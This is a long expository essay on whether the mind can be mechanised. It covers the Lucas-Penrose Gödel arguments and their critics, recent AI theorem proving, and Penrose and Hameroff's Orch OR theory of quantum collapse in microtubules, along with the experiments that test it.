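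Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives a short proof that either no formal system produces exactly the statements an idealised human mathematician could prove, or some problem is absolutely unsolvable. This mathematician has unlimited time and no lapses of attention, and the proof assumes that everything they could prove is true. Suppose some formal system F produces exactly those statements. Then F is consistent, so by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem there is a truth that F does not prove. The mathematician could not prove it either, nor could they prove its negation, which is false. They could therefore never settle the question, so it is absolutely unsolvable.

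Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He was convinced that the first half was true and the second false, but did not think he could prove it. He allowed that a theorem-proving machine might exist that matched human mathematical intuition exactly, but his theorems ruled out our knowing both the machine's exact specification and that it worked correctly.

In 1961, Lucas claimed to have established the first half. Suppose someone offers a machine as a model of my mind. The machine corresponds to some formal system F, so we can construct a sentence G(F) that the machine cannot prove. But I can see that G(F) is true, so the machine is not a model of my mind. The same reasoning seems to work against any machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* credits Penrose with reviving the argument in two books, *The Emperor's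 New Mind* and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that F can prove that conditional too. To go beyond what F can prove, Lucas has to know that F is consistent, and he might have no idea whether a system complicated enough to model a human mind is consistent.

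Koellner shows how hard it can be to know whether even a short list of axioms is consistent. Take Peano arithmetic and add the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as an extra axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, because if it were false, a finite calculation could expose a counterexample and the system would contradict itself. When Koellner was writing in 2018, nobody knew whether it was consistent. The answer came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof by an AI system, as De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Anyone who could tell whether *every* formal system is consistent would have the equivalent of an oracle for the halting problem. Lucas cannot assume that human minds have one, because that is what he is trying to prove.

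### Penrose's version with halting programs

Penrose restated the argument in terms of programs, which removes most of the formal logic. In his version, every program has a number, and a program P takes a number *m* and tries to determine whether program *m* halts when given its own number as input. P may output "halts" or "runs forever", or it may run forever without answering, but any answer it gives must be correct.

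From P we can build another program, P*, as we built D from H in the proof that no program solves the halting problem. Given *m*, P* runs P on *m*, then loops forever if P outputs "halts" and stops if P outputs "runs forever". If we give P the number of P*, *p**, either answer would be wrong, as before. H could not exist because it had to answer, but P does not have to. Since P is never wrong, it gives no answer.

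But if P gives no answer, P* waits forever. So P* does run forever on its own number. We have just proved this, but P can never output it.

The simplest example of P runs program *m* on *m* and outputs "halts" if it stops. P is never wrong, but it never detects a program that runs forever. In this case, P* loops forever if program *m* stops and keeps waiting if it doesn't, so P* never halts on any input. We can see this easily, but P runs P*, which runs P, which runs P*, without end.

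Penrose takes this to show that if a program proposed as a model of mathematicians' methods is sound, meaning that it never yields a falsehood, we can find a truth that it misses. He concludes that mathematicians do not use any "knowably sound" algorithm. Since he thinks they can in principle know that their own methods are sound, he infers that they do not use an algorithm at all.

The physicist Henry Stapp (1994), in *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, objected that Penrose assumes a single program could cover every way in which people come to know that a program never halts. Stapp thought it incredible that one fixed rule could find the solution to every soluble problem in number theory. But if brains are computable, simulating a mathematician working on the question until they answer it is such a rule, though the simulated mathematician would still have to search for the proof. Stapp's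 better point is that the rules that govern a brain apply to its atoms, and nobody can know them in the way that mathematicians know the axioms of arithmetic.

### Whether we can know that a program is never wrong

We reached the right answer about P* only because we started with the information that P is never wrong, whereas P was given only the number *p**. For a fair comparison, we would have to start with only that number too. We could check mechanically that program *p** has the form of P* for a certain P, but we would then have to find out whether P is ever wrong. If P wrongly outputs "runs forever" when given *p**, then P* halts, and anyone who trusted P would be mistaken.

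The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made essentially this objection to Lucas in 1967. *A short note on the significance of the Penrose-halting theorem* (2025), in the *Bulletin of Symbolic Logic*, adds a proof that no program can recognise, in general, which programs are never wrong. Suppose that a program S could. We could then build a program X that works like this:

1. Given *m*, X checks whether program *m* has the form N* for some program N.
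2. If so, X uses S to find out whether N is ever wrong.
3. If N is never wrong, X outputs "runs forever". In all other cases X gives no answer.

X answers only when Penrose's theorem guarantees that the answer is right, so X is never wrong. When X is given the number of X*, it finds that X* has the right form, S confirms that X is never wrong, and X outputs "runs forever". But by the theorem, a program that is never wrong gives no answer about its own starred version. This is a contradiction, so S cannot exist.

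Penrose's argument depends on people being able to recognise a never-wrong program whenever they meet one, which no Turing machine can do. If people had this ability, they would surpass every machine, but the argument gives no reason to think that they have it, and assuming that they do begs the question.

Penrose noticed that a computer can also construct P* from P, so a program can generate truths that other programs cannot establish. He wondered whether the computer would know that P* never halts. But people know this only if they know that P is never wrong, and a computer given that information could draw the same conclusion.

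A correspondent named Molyneux suggested another version, which applies the theorem to oneself. Suppose that I am P, know my own program, and know that I am never wrong. Then I can infer that P* runs forever on its own number, which P cannot infer. This contradiction seems to show that I am not P, but it also disappears if I am P and cannot know that I am never wrong. A program could contain a routine that checks whether other programs are ever wrong and succeeds on many of them, but the routine would have to run forever when applied to the whole program that contains it.

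Two results that Koellner describes make this possibility precise. Both concern axioms about truth and about what an idealised mathematician can know, which the logician William Reinhardt studied in the 1980s. The axioms very generously assume that the mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, even those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, draws every inference, is never wrong, and knows what they know. Reinhardt proved that such a mathematician could not know of any particular Turing machine "I am that machine", but also that the axioms are consistent with the mathematician *being* a Turing machine. In 2000, Timothy Carlson proved that the axioms are even consistent with the mathematician knowing that they are some Turing machine, as long as they cannot know which one.

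These axioms seem to include everything that Lucas and Penrose assumed in their early arguments. If so, those assumptions cannot establish that the mind is not a machine, and a successful argument needs a new premise.

### Penrose's second argument

Penrose had a new argument in *Shadows of the Mind*, though most of the book's reviewers overlooked it. Chalmers did not, and he thought it much better than the first because it does not require anyone to examine a program and see that it is sound. In outline, it goes like this:

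1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures all the methods of proof available to me.
2. My methods are sound, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the extra axiom "I am F", because adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound.
3. So, on this supposition, G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, and F′ is supposed to capture everything I can derive from that supposition.
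6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers thought that the fault lay in the claim to know that my methods are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a computer. Take any reasoner who knows basic arithmetic, and suppose four things about them:

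- If they can assert A, they can assert that they believe A.
- They know that they draw simple logical inferences from their beliefs.
- They know that whenever they believe A, they believe that they believe it.
- They know that they never believe a contradiction.

By a construction like Gödel's, there is a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". The reasoner can argue, "If I believed G, I would believe that I don't believe G, because the two are equivalent. I would also believe that I do believe G. That would be a contradiction, and I never believe contradictions, so I don't believe G." But this conclusion is equivalent to G, so the reasoner now believes G and knows it, which contradicts the conclusion that they don't.

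The proof does not involve computation, so it also applies to a reasoner with an oracle or a non-physical mind. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound but cannot know it with the certainty that Penrose requires.

In his replies to the book's critics, Penrose (1996) answered that the contradiction arises only if a reasoner's certainty covers statements of every kind. He limits that certainty to non-halting statements, meaning statements that a particular program never halts. A reasoner who outputs all the true non-halting statements and nothing else can privately believe that all their outputs are true without contradiction, because Chalmers's sentence G is not a non-halting statement, so the reasoner never has to assert or deny it.

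Penrose is right about this imaginary reasoner, but as he points out, it is an oracle and not a computer. For a computer, the restriction doesn't help. If F is a formal system, then by Hilbert's observation "every non-halting statement that F proves is true" is equivalent to "F is consistent", which is itself a non-halting statement. So it is among the statements that F is supposed to establish with certainty, but the second incompleteness theorem prevents F from proving it. A mathematician who was a computer therefore could not prove, from a correct description of their own methods, that those methods are sound.

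Penrose finds this unbelievable. He says the whole point of a proof is to instil belief, so mathematicians who use certain methods must believe those methods are sound. But a mathematician can be convinced by each proof without also having a proof that they will never accept a mistaken argument. The second argument requires that further proof, and Penrose does not supply it.

Logicians who tried to formalise the argument ran into related difficulties. It needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability, where paradoxes like "this sentence is false" arise. Stewart Shapiro's *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* argues that the premises are inconsistent if these notions are unrestricted, and that the usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or require further presuppositions. Johannes Stern's *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*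 proves that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation. Stern constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy yields a sound argument, but he finds that argument implausible. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) develops another system of this kind and proves Gödel's original disjunction in it.

### Mistakes, ideals and unknowable programs

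The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, argued against the idea that mathematicians' reasoning is sound. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody published the error in it for eleven years. McDermott accepts that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm, but he calls this conclusion "correct but harmless" to artificial intelligence, because nobody should have thought that they did. That conclusion leaves open whether algorithms could be as good as human mathematicians and just as fallible.

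McDermott also thinks Penrose confuses two kinds of formal system. A computer is a formal system in the sense that exact rules take it from one state to the next, but the sentences it prints need not be the theorems of a consistent theory. His example is a program that responds to any sentence by printing that sentence and its negation. The rules governing the machine's states are consistent, although its output is contradictory. So if someone convinced me that a program was a copy of my mind, I would have no reason to think that everything it printed was true.

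Penrose replied that individual errors do not affect his argument, because mathematicians can correct them and he is concerned with what human mathematical understanding can establish in principle. If that understanding were unsound in principle, he says, all of science would collapse, since science depends on mathematics. Chalmers also declined to rest his case on human error, because he thought it implausible that our mistakes are what enable us to see the truth of Gödel sentences.

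Even so, a sound ideal would not make actual mathematicians non-computable. Penrose saw this gap and asked how mere computers could strive for, and get close to, an ideal that is not computable. The method described earlier for approximating a non-computable number shows how. It runs every program for longer and longer, corrects a digit whenever a program halts, and eventually gets each digit right. A program can therefore correct its errors against a standard that no Turing machine can compute. Mathematicians are vastly better at this, but correcting themselves does not show that they are doing something non-computable.

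Penrose also tried to filter out the errors by limiting the length of the statements and considering what a large population of robot mathematicians would agree on. McDermott compares this to giving the human mathematical community 500 years to work on a question and another 500 to look for mistakes in the answer. He accepts that if the process never went wrong, a program that reproduced it would have to miss some truth. But to find that truth, we would need the program, which would have to simulate many mathematicians and much of their surroundings, and a proof that its answers were always right. McDermott doubts that anyone could have either.

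That leaves the possibility Gödel allowed, that a sound program captures human mathematics but nobody can recognise it as sound. Penrose thinks this far-fetched because mathematicians can explain their methods to one another, so those methods ought to be knowable. He argued that we could see that each axiom and rule was valid. Chalmers answered that a program simulating a brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. A theorem by the logician William Craig guarantees an equivalent list, but its rules might be about as complicated as the brain itself.

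Penrose then turned to where such a program could have come from. Natural selection did not test our ancestors on advanced set theory, so he thinks it must have favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. And if engineers built a robot mathematician, they would know the procedures they used, even if the resulting program was too complicated to follow. But people can know how a program was made without knowing that it is never wrong. Engineers know exactly how they train a neural network and can read every number in it, yet this does not prove that its answers are always true.

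Feferman agreed with Penrose's conclusion but thought Gödel's theorem added nothing to the case for it. He found computational models of the mind extremely implausible because mathematicians find proofs through "heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration", not by searching mechanically. Penrose assumes that we know a system is consistent because we understand what it is about and see that its axioms are true. Feferman replied that mathematicians can also establish consistency by reducing one system to another that they have better reasons to trust. He also thought it highly debatable whether the theory of infinite sets has a definite subject matter for its axioms to be true of.

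Feferman also found several technical errors in the book. For instance, Penrose had wrongly written that adding G(F) to a consistent system always gives a consistent system. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a consistent system, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But adding the true statement that this new system is consistent makes it inconsistent, because that statement implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the false axiom. Penrose accepted Feferman's corrections, and both men agreed that they did not affect the main argument. The example shows why Penrose needs soundness and not just consistency, since a consistent system may be wrong about whether a program halts.

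### Machine mathematics

Penrose also predicted in 1996 that, in most cases, sensitive enough questioning would eventually reveal a computer's lack of genuine understanding. *Shadows of the Mind* contains a dialogue between a robot mathematician and its maker, but he did not believe that any computer could really talk as fluently as the robot. Feferman thought that understanding was an aspect of mathematical thought "that machines cannot share with us".

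In 2026, AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. One example is VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids work similarly, with many more terms. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large grid using only addition and multiplication. Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent, in the sense that the number of operations must eventually outgrow any fixed power of the grid's size.

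On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of the algebraic version of P ≠ NP. The 70-page paper lists Anthropic's model Claude as its only author and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (新智元, *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*, 2026). Less than four hours later, OpenAI released its own AI's proof, which takes a different route. Anthropic's proof shows that at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)) operations are needed, and OpenAI's shows that at least exp(Ω(log^(5/4) *n*)) are (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of *n*, but far more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ operations the best known method takes.

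Few specialists expected such rapid progress. In June 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that there was a "huge chasm" between the problems AI had solved and the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. By the end of November, AI had solved two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and the problem on the equations of fluid flow.

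These systems run on digital chips, so a Turing machine could do everything they do. That is strong evidence that finding deep and original proofs does not require non-computable physics. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) adds that nobody had to build in a special capacity for self-reference, which Penrose had thought crucial. The systems became able to discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem as a by-product of training. The systems also weaken Penrose's claim that neither evolution nor engineering could plausibly produce a program with general mathematical ability. Engineers have now produced such programs, which are complicated and fallible, as McDermott expected.

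Given enough time, a Turing machine that tries every proof will find a proof of any theorem provable from the usual axioms, so Penrose's in-principle argument does not rule out a computer proving VP ≠ VNP. His claim is about all the truths that people could ever establish, and no list of machine-made theorems can settle it. If Lean is consistent, neither a computer nor a person who accepts only proofs written in Lean can ever prove that it is.

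Gödel distinguished practical limits from in-principle ones. In 1956, he wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann that if a machine could find proofs of length *n* in about *n* or *n*² steps, it could completely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. Yet he believed that the mind surpasses every machine. The forum essay *Paradigms for computation* accordingly does not call Lucas and Penrose empirically refuted, though its author thinks "the writing is pretty clearly on the wall".

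De Toffoli and Duede defend human insight in another way. They argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people understanding, and that the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets neither standard. Some AI proofs do give people understanding, at least after a lot of work. Aaronson (2026) describes how Dana Moshkovitz spent weeks studying OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in complexity theory, with several colleagues and an AI model, and then explained it at a whiteboard. De Toffoli and Duede's point is about what mathematics is for, so even if they are right, a computer could still produce every line that a mathematician writes.

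The success of these systems counts against Penrose's predictions about performance, but his in-principle argument depends on its premises. The unpersuasive premise is that we can know with mathematical certainty that our own reasoning is sound. Chalmers and McDermott objected to it in 1995, when computers could do very little original mathematics, and their objections do not depend on the progress computers have made since.

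## Penrose's proposal for non-computable physics in the brain

Penrose holds that human thought is non-computable, that the mind is physical, and that the known laws of physics are essentially computable. His position therefore requires an undiscovered, non-computable law that affects what happens inside brain cells. *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) explains that he saw only one serious place to look for it, an unsolved problem in quantum theory.

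In quantum theory, the state of a system changes in two ways. A system left alone changes smoothly and deterministically, following the Schrödinger equation. The equation allows superpositions, which are states that combine alternatives, such as an electron being in two places. But when someone measures the electron's position, they find it in one place, and the theory gives only the probability of each result. Physicists call this second kind of change the collapse of the quantum state, and they disagree about what it is. A measuring device is made of atoms, so according to the Schrödinger equation, it should end up in a superposition too.

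Some physicists conclude that every possible result of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of the world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined Penrose in a panel discussion in 2016, reports in *Can computers become conscious?* that Penrose agrees current quantum mechanics implies this. Penrose finds the conclusion absurd and infers that the theory is incomplete. He thinks collapse is a real physical event with its own law, which is still unknown and so might be non-computable.

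### Whether behaviour can show that physics is non-computable

The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubts that facts about mathematicians could tell us anything about the laws of physics. In *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995), a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, he argues that physicists test their theories by how bodies move. Mathematicians could therefore refute computable physics only by moving in some way that it cannot account for, for example when typing answers to questions. Penrose makes a claim of this kind when he predicts that questioning would eventually expose a computer.

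Maudlin replies that a person can take in only a limited amount of information. If nobody could follow a question that took 100,000 years to pronounce, then a person could have only finitely many conversations, and a program could store a table with a suitable reply for every point in each of them. The table would be far too big to build, but it is finite, so a Turing machine could use it. A Turing machine could therefore reproduce any record of what a person says and does.

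Penrose considered a program that recites theorems, and replied that a computer might get everything right by chance, though the odds against this are absurd. Maudlin finds this reply puzzling, because a program with the right table of answers would be right every time. Penrose may mean that nobody could fill in the table without understanding the questions. It is reasonable to ask where the answers come from, but that depends on what happens inside the brain, which the answers alone do not settle.

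Maudlin accepts that a brain could work in a non-computable way and still produce computable answers. He imagines a mathematician who tests whether every whole number is the sum of four squares by checking all of them. No Turing machine can finish infinitely many checks, but one can print the same answer, "yes". So Penrose could limit his claim to the brain's inner workings. Maudlin objects that the book supports that claim only with arguments about behaviour, and that the word "computational" obscures the difference between the two. A computer could perhaps simulate every atom in mathematicians' brains, as it can simulate the planets, even if mathematicians do not reason by algorithm.

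This objection removes one reason to believe that collapse is non-computable, but it does not refute the idea. Any remaining support would have to come from physics and neuroscience.

### How long a superposition should last

Penrose calls his version of collapse "objective reduction", because it happens whether or not anybody is observing. It starts from general relativity, in which mass curves space and time. An object in a superposition of two places would produce a superposition of two slightly different spacetimes. Penrose argues that there is no well-defined way to say how such a combination changes with time, which leaves its energy slightly uncertain. He concludes that it is unstable and decays into one alternative or the other, much as a radioactive atom decays. The average lifetime is

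τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. If the branches are the same object in two places, E_G is the energy needed to pull one copy away from the other against their mutual gravity. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed a similar formula earlier, by a different route.

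The heavier the object and the further apart its two positions, the larger E_G is and the sooner the collapse comes. By Hameroff and Penrose's estimates, an isolated electron could stay in a superposition for thousands of years or more, while a ten-kilogram cat would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds,

E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) / 0.025 ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

In this case, E_G is about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature. (Hameroff and Penrose print 10⁻²⁹ joules, more than 2,000 times what their formula gives.) Critics think so small an energy could not affect a protein. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G only determines how long the superposition lasts and does not push anything.

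Nobody has tested the formula directly, because a test needs a fairly heavy object in a long-lived superposition. Penrose and colleagues proposed using a tiny mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, which should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) describes how far experiments were from this. Physicists had put rubidium atoms into superpositions half a metre wide, but an atom weighs only about 10⁻²⁵ kilograms. They had also put around 10¹⁶ carbon atoms into a shared superposition, but it lasted only about 10⁻¹² seconds.

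### Collapses in microtubules

When Penrose published *The Emperor's New Mind*, he had no candidate for the part of the brain where non-computable physics might operate. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, suggested microtubules, and the two began working together in the early 1990s. Microtubules are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and serve as tracks for transport. They are made of a protein called tubulin, and a neuron contains about a billion tubulins.

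Their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), supposes that each tubulin can be in either of two states or in a superposition of both. While neurons add up the signals they receive, tubulins in many of them enter one shared superposition and carry out a kind of quantum computation. The superposition collapses when it reaches its limit. The collapse is a moment of conscious experience, and it leaves the tubulins in definite states that influence whether the neurons fire. "Orchestrated" refers to how signals from other neurons organise the superposition before it collapses.

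Hameroff and Penrose took 25 milliseconds as the length of a conscious moment, because rhythms of about 40 cycles a second accompany consciousness, and calculated how much tubulin a collapse of that duration requires. They assumed that each atomic nucleus in a tubulin moves by about its own width between the tubulin's two states, and that the mass of each nucleus is packed into a sphere 2.5 femtometres in radius (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres). A carbon nucleus of mass *m* then contributes about *Gm*² divided by that radius, or 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so a 25-millisecond collapse takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin weighs as much as 9,000 carbon atoms, so this is about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, compared with the 2 × 10¹⁰ that Hameroff and Penrose give. If a thousandth of the tubulin in each neuron takes part, their figure corresponds to 20,000 neurons, a plausible number for a single thought or perception.

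In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose added an alternative that needs much briefer superpositions. Two vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz drift in and out of step 40 times a second, so a 40-hertz brain rhythm could come from collapses that each take about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Faster collapse requires more mass, though, and they estimated that this version would involve a billion neurons.

### What the theory leaves open

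If all of this were right, it would still not follow that the brain does anything non-computable. The proposal also needs the following:

- a non-computable law that fixes which state each collapse selects, where standard quantum theory has only probabilities
- a way for the selected states to change when neurons fire, since otherwise nobody's thoughts or actions would be any different
- reliability, both in shielding the superposition from disturbance and in giving mathematicians true answers, because a law can be non-computable without having anything to do with mathematical truth
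- a reason why natural selection could have built and kept such a system.

The non-computable law is the most important of these, and there is no theory of it. The formula for τ gives only an average time, and Hameroff and Penrose treat the moment of each collapse as random. They write that the reduction "could act to select specific states" by some new non-computational physics, but they do not say what that physics is.

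Maudlin pointed out in 1995 that random timing doesn't help Penrose. If mathematicians' conclusions depended on exactly when the collapses happened, they would disagree with one another at random. If the conclusions don't depend on the timing, a rival theory with computable collapses would predict the same ones. Penrose could answer that the non-computable part is which state a collapse selects, rather than when it happens. That answer is consistent, but it can't be checked without a law for how the state is selected.

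Hameroff and Penrose only sketch how a collapse would affect neurons. They cite recordings from awake animals in which the voltage at which a neuron fires varies from one spike to the next by more than the standard neuron model allows, and they suggest that microtubules are responsible. Other kinds of noise inside the cell could also produce this variation, and no calculation shows how a collapse would change the firing voltage.

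Penrose and Hameroff suggest that early microtubules did useful quantum computing without ever reaching the point of collapse, and that better shielding came later, followed by conscious moments and finally non-computable understanding. This account assumes that collapses give useful outcomes. In the 2016 debate, Penrose relied on his evolutionary argument instead of Gödel's theorem. Aaronson replied that if natural selection had had to produce an ability to prove theorems, we would expect only a few eccentrics to be obsessed with mathematical truth, which is what we find.

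Only shielding has received detailed calculation, and the results are in dispute.

### Whether the superposition could last

Particles that bump into a superposed object carry away information about which position it is in. This is called decoherence, and it spreads the superposition into the surroundings. Orch OR would then fail, because the mass of the surroundings would cause the collapse, and Hameroff and Penrose say the environment's randomness would completely mask any non-computable influence. The shared superposition therefore has to stay isolated until it collapses by itself.

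In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) estimated how long quantum superpositions could last in the brain. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be on both sides of the cell membrane at once, and collisions would destroy the superposition in around 10⁻²⁰ seconds. In microtubules, he considered a travelling "kink", the boundary between stretches of tubulin with opposite electrical polarity. A superposition of a kink in two places would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, even counting only the pull of the nearest ion. Both times are far shorter than those of thought and speech, which take between a hundredth of a second and a second.

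Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agreed with Tegmark about neurons but replied that Orch OR contains no superposed kinks. Tegmark had separated the two positions by at least 24 nanometres, whereas the theory needs to move nuclei only by femtometres, about ten million times less. With this and other corrections, they estimated that superpositions would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions shorter-lived as the temperature approaches absolute zero, the opposite of what is observed. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to their corrected formula.

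Hagan and colleagues' corrected times are still at least 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse. They proposed that a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules and keeps ions away, which would extend the time to between 10 and 100 milliseconds.

The correction for distance also looks doubtful for the later form of the theory. Orch OR originally supposed that tubulin changed shape, but critics objected that this would take too much energy and give off too much heat. Hameroff and Penrose now rely on shifts of electric charge inside the protein, in which they say an electron moves by about a nanometre and displaces a nucleus by a few femtometres. Surrounding ions respond to charge, so the electron's movement should set the rate of decoherence, which removes most of the correction's ten-millionfold gain. Hameroff and Penrose also suggest using electron spins, which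 might be easier to isolate, but they concede that it is less clear how spins would move nuclei. Unless the nuclei move, E_G is far too small.

Other estimates vary widely. *Quantum Models of Mind*, for instance, gives 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for two ways of modelling the surroundings. A measurement would be better than any of these. Hameroff and Penrose cite experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan, which found that single microtubules conduct electricity unusually well at certain frequencies, including some around 10 kilohertz. They read this as coherence lasting 10⁻⁴ seconds. But ordinary electrical circuits also resonate, so a resonance does not show that anything is in a superposition. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* is a recent argument for measuring quantum coherence in microtubules directly.

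### The search for radiation underground

Penrose's formula gives the lifetime of a superposition but doesn't describe how it collapses. Diósi proposed a model in which collapse is a random process that constantly jostles every particle. Charged particles give off radiation when jostled, so all ordinary matter should emit a very faint glow of X-rays and gamma rays.

The amount of radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, where R₀ is the distance over which the model spreads the mass of each nucleus. The mass has to be spread out because the formula for E_G gives infinity for point particles. Diósi treats R₀ as a number for experiments to determine. Penrose's approach ties it to how far quantum and thermal motion spreads the nucleus in the material, which is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres for a cold germanium crystal.

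Donadi and colleagues looked for the glow with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks almost all cosmic rays. In about 62 days they recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, compared with the 506 they expected from known radioactivity. They concluded that R₀ is at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, with 95% probability. Penrose's value is about eleven times smaller, and by their formula it would have produced roughly 140,000 events.

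This rules out only Diósi's model combined with Penrose's value for R₀. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), who include Diósi and two other members of the original team, complain in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* that people sometimes shorten the result to "gravity-related collapse is ruled out". Since then, the XENONnT dark-matter detector has raised the lower limit on R₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. But all these experiments test Diósi's random jostling. They do not test Penrose's formula alone, because it predicts no radiation.

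Several of the same physicists applied the result to Orch OR in 2022. *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (McQueen, 2023) reports their conclusion that a 25-millisecond collapse would need 4 × 10²³ tubulins in 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, whereas a human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. So many are needed because shifting a nucleus by a few femtometres hardly changes the arrangement of mass if the mass is spread over a much larger distance, R₀. The nucleus's contribution to E_G then falls roughly as 1/R₀³. Raising R₀ from 2.5 femtometres to the experimental limit of 54,000 femtometres reduces that contribution by a factor of about 10¹³, and the number of tubulins has to rise to match.

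The philosopher McQueen agrees that this version of Orch OR has been ruled out but says nobody ever held it. Penrose thinks collapse is instantaneous and works backwards in time, so the particle turns out to have been in one place all along and nothing jolts it. McQueen admits this idea has no exact mathematical formulation, but he thinks it is reasonable to wait for better concepts. Catalina Curceanu, one of the physicists, told the Foundational Questions Institute that a revised model "could leave the door open for Orch OR theory" (*Collapsing a leading theory*, 2022).

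Part of the problem remains even without Diósi's model. The figure of 20,000 neurons assumes that nuclear mass is packed into 2.5 femtometres, but under Penrose's own approach the relevant length is the spread of the nucleus in the material. If nuclei in microtubules are as spread out as those in cold germanium, about 5,000 femtometres, the same scaling gives around 1.6 × 10²⁰ tubulins, more than an entire brain contains. Nuclei in warm, flexible protein are unlikely to be less spread out. This is a rough calculation, and Hameroff and Penrose warn of a "large uncertainty" about the smearing, but that uncertainty is large enough to span the difference between a small group of neurons and the whole brain.

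### Microtubules and anaesthetics

The most active experimental work on Orch OR concerns anaesthesia, which is how Hameroff came to the subject. If consciousness depends on microtubules, anaesthetic gases might work by disrupting them. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this with a drug that binds to microtubules and stabilises them. They injected male rats with either the drug or an inactive solution, exposed them to 4% isoflurane, and measured the time until a rat placed on its back failed to turn over. According to *Conscious active inference II*, a later paper from the same laboratory, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average after the drug than before it, a large effect (Cohen's d of 1.9). *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, mentions another study that broadly replicated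 the result with other microtubule drugs. Surgery patients who had received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy also showed slight resistance to anaesthesia.

Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues that Orch OR specifically predicts such findings. They are good evidence that microtubules affect how quickly isoflurane works, but the reason need not be quantum. Microtubules carry supplies to the synapses, where neurons pass signals, and *Macroscopic quantum effects in the brain* describes how damage to this transport would reduce the release of glutamate, a signalling chemical. Isoflurane also has many other effects. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* concerns a protein that releases calcium inside cells. Chang, Mazuera and colleagues (2026), in *The volatile anesthetic isoflurane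 causes global suppression of neuronal activity*, imaged individual neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and found that the gas suppressed activity across the nervous system. They note that such anaesthetics have so many effects that it is hard to tell which ones matter most.

Defenders of Orch OR reply in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* that decades of work on receptors have not fully explained anaesthesia. This gap is a reason to study microtubules, but it does not support any particular account of what happens in them.

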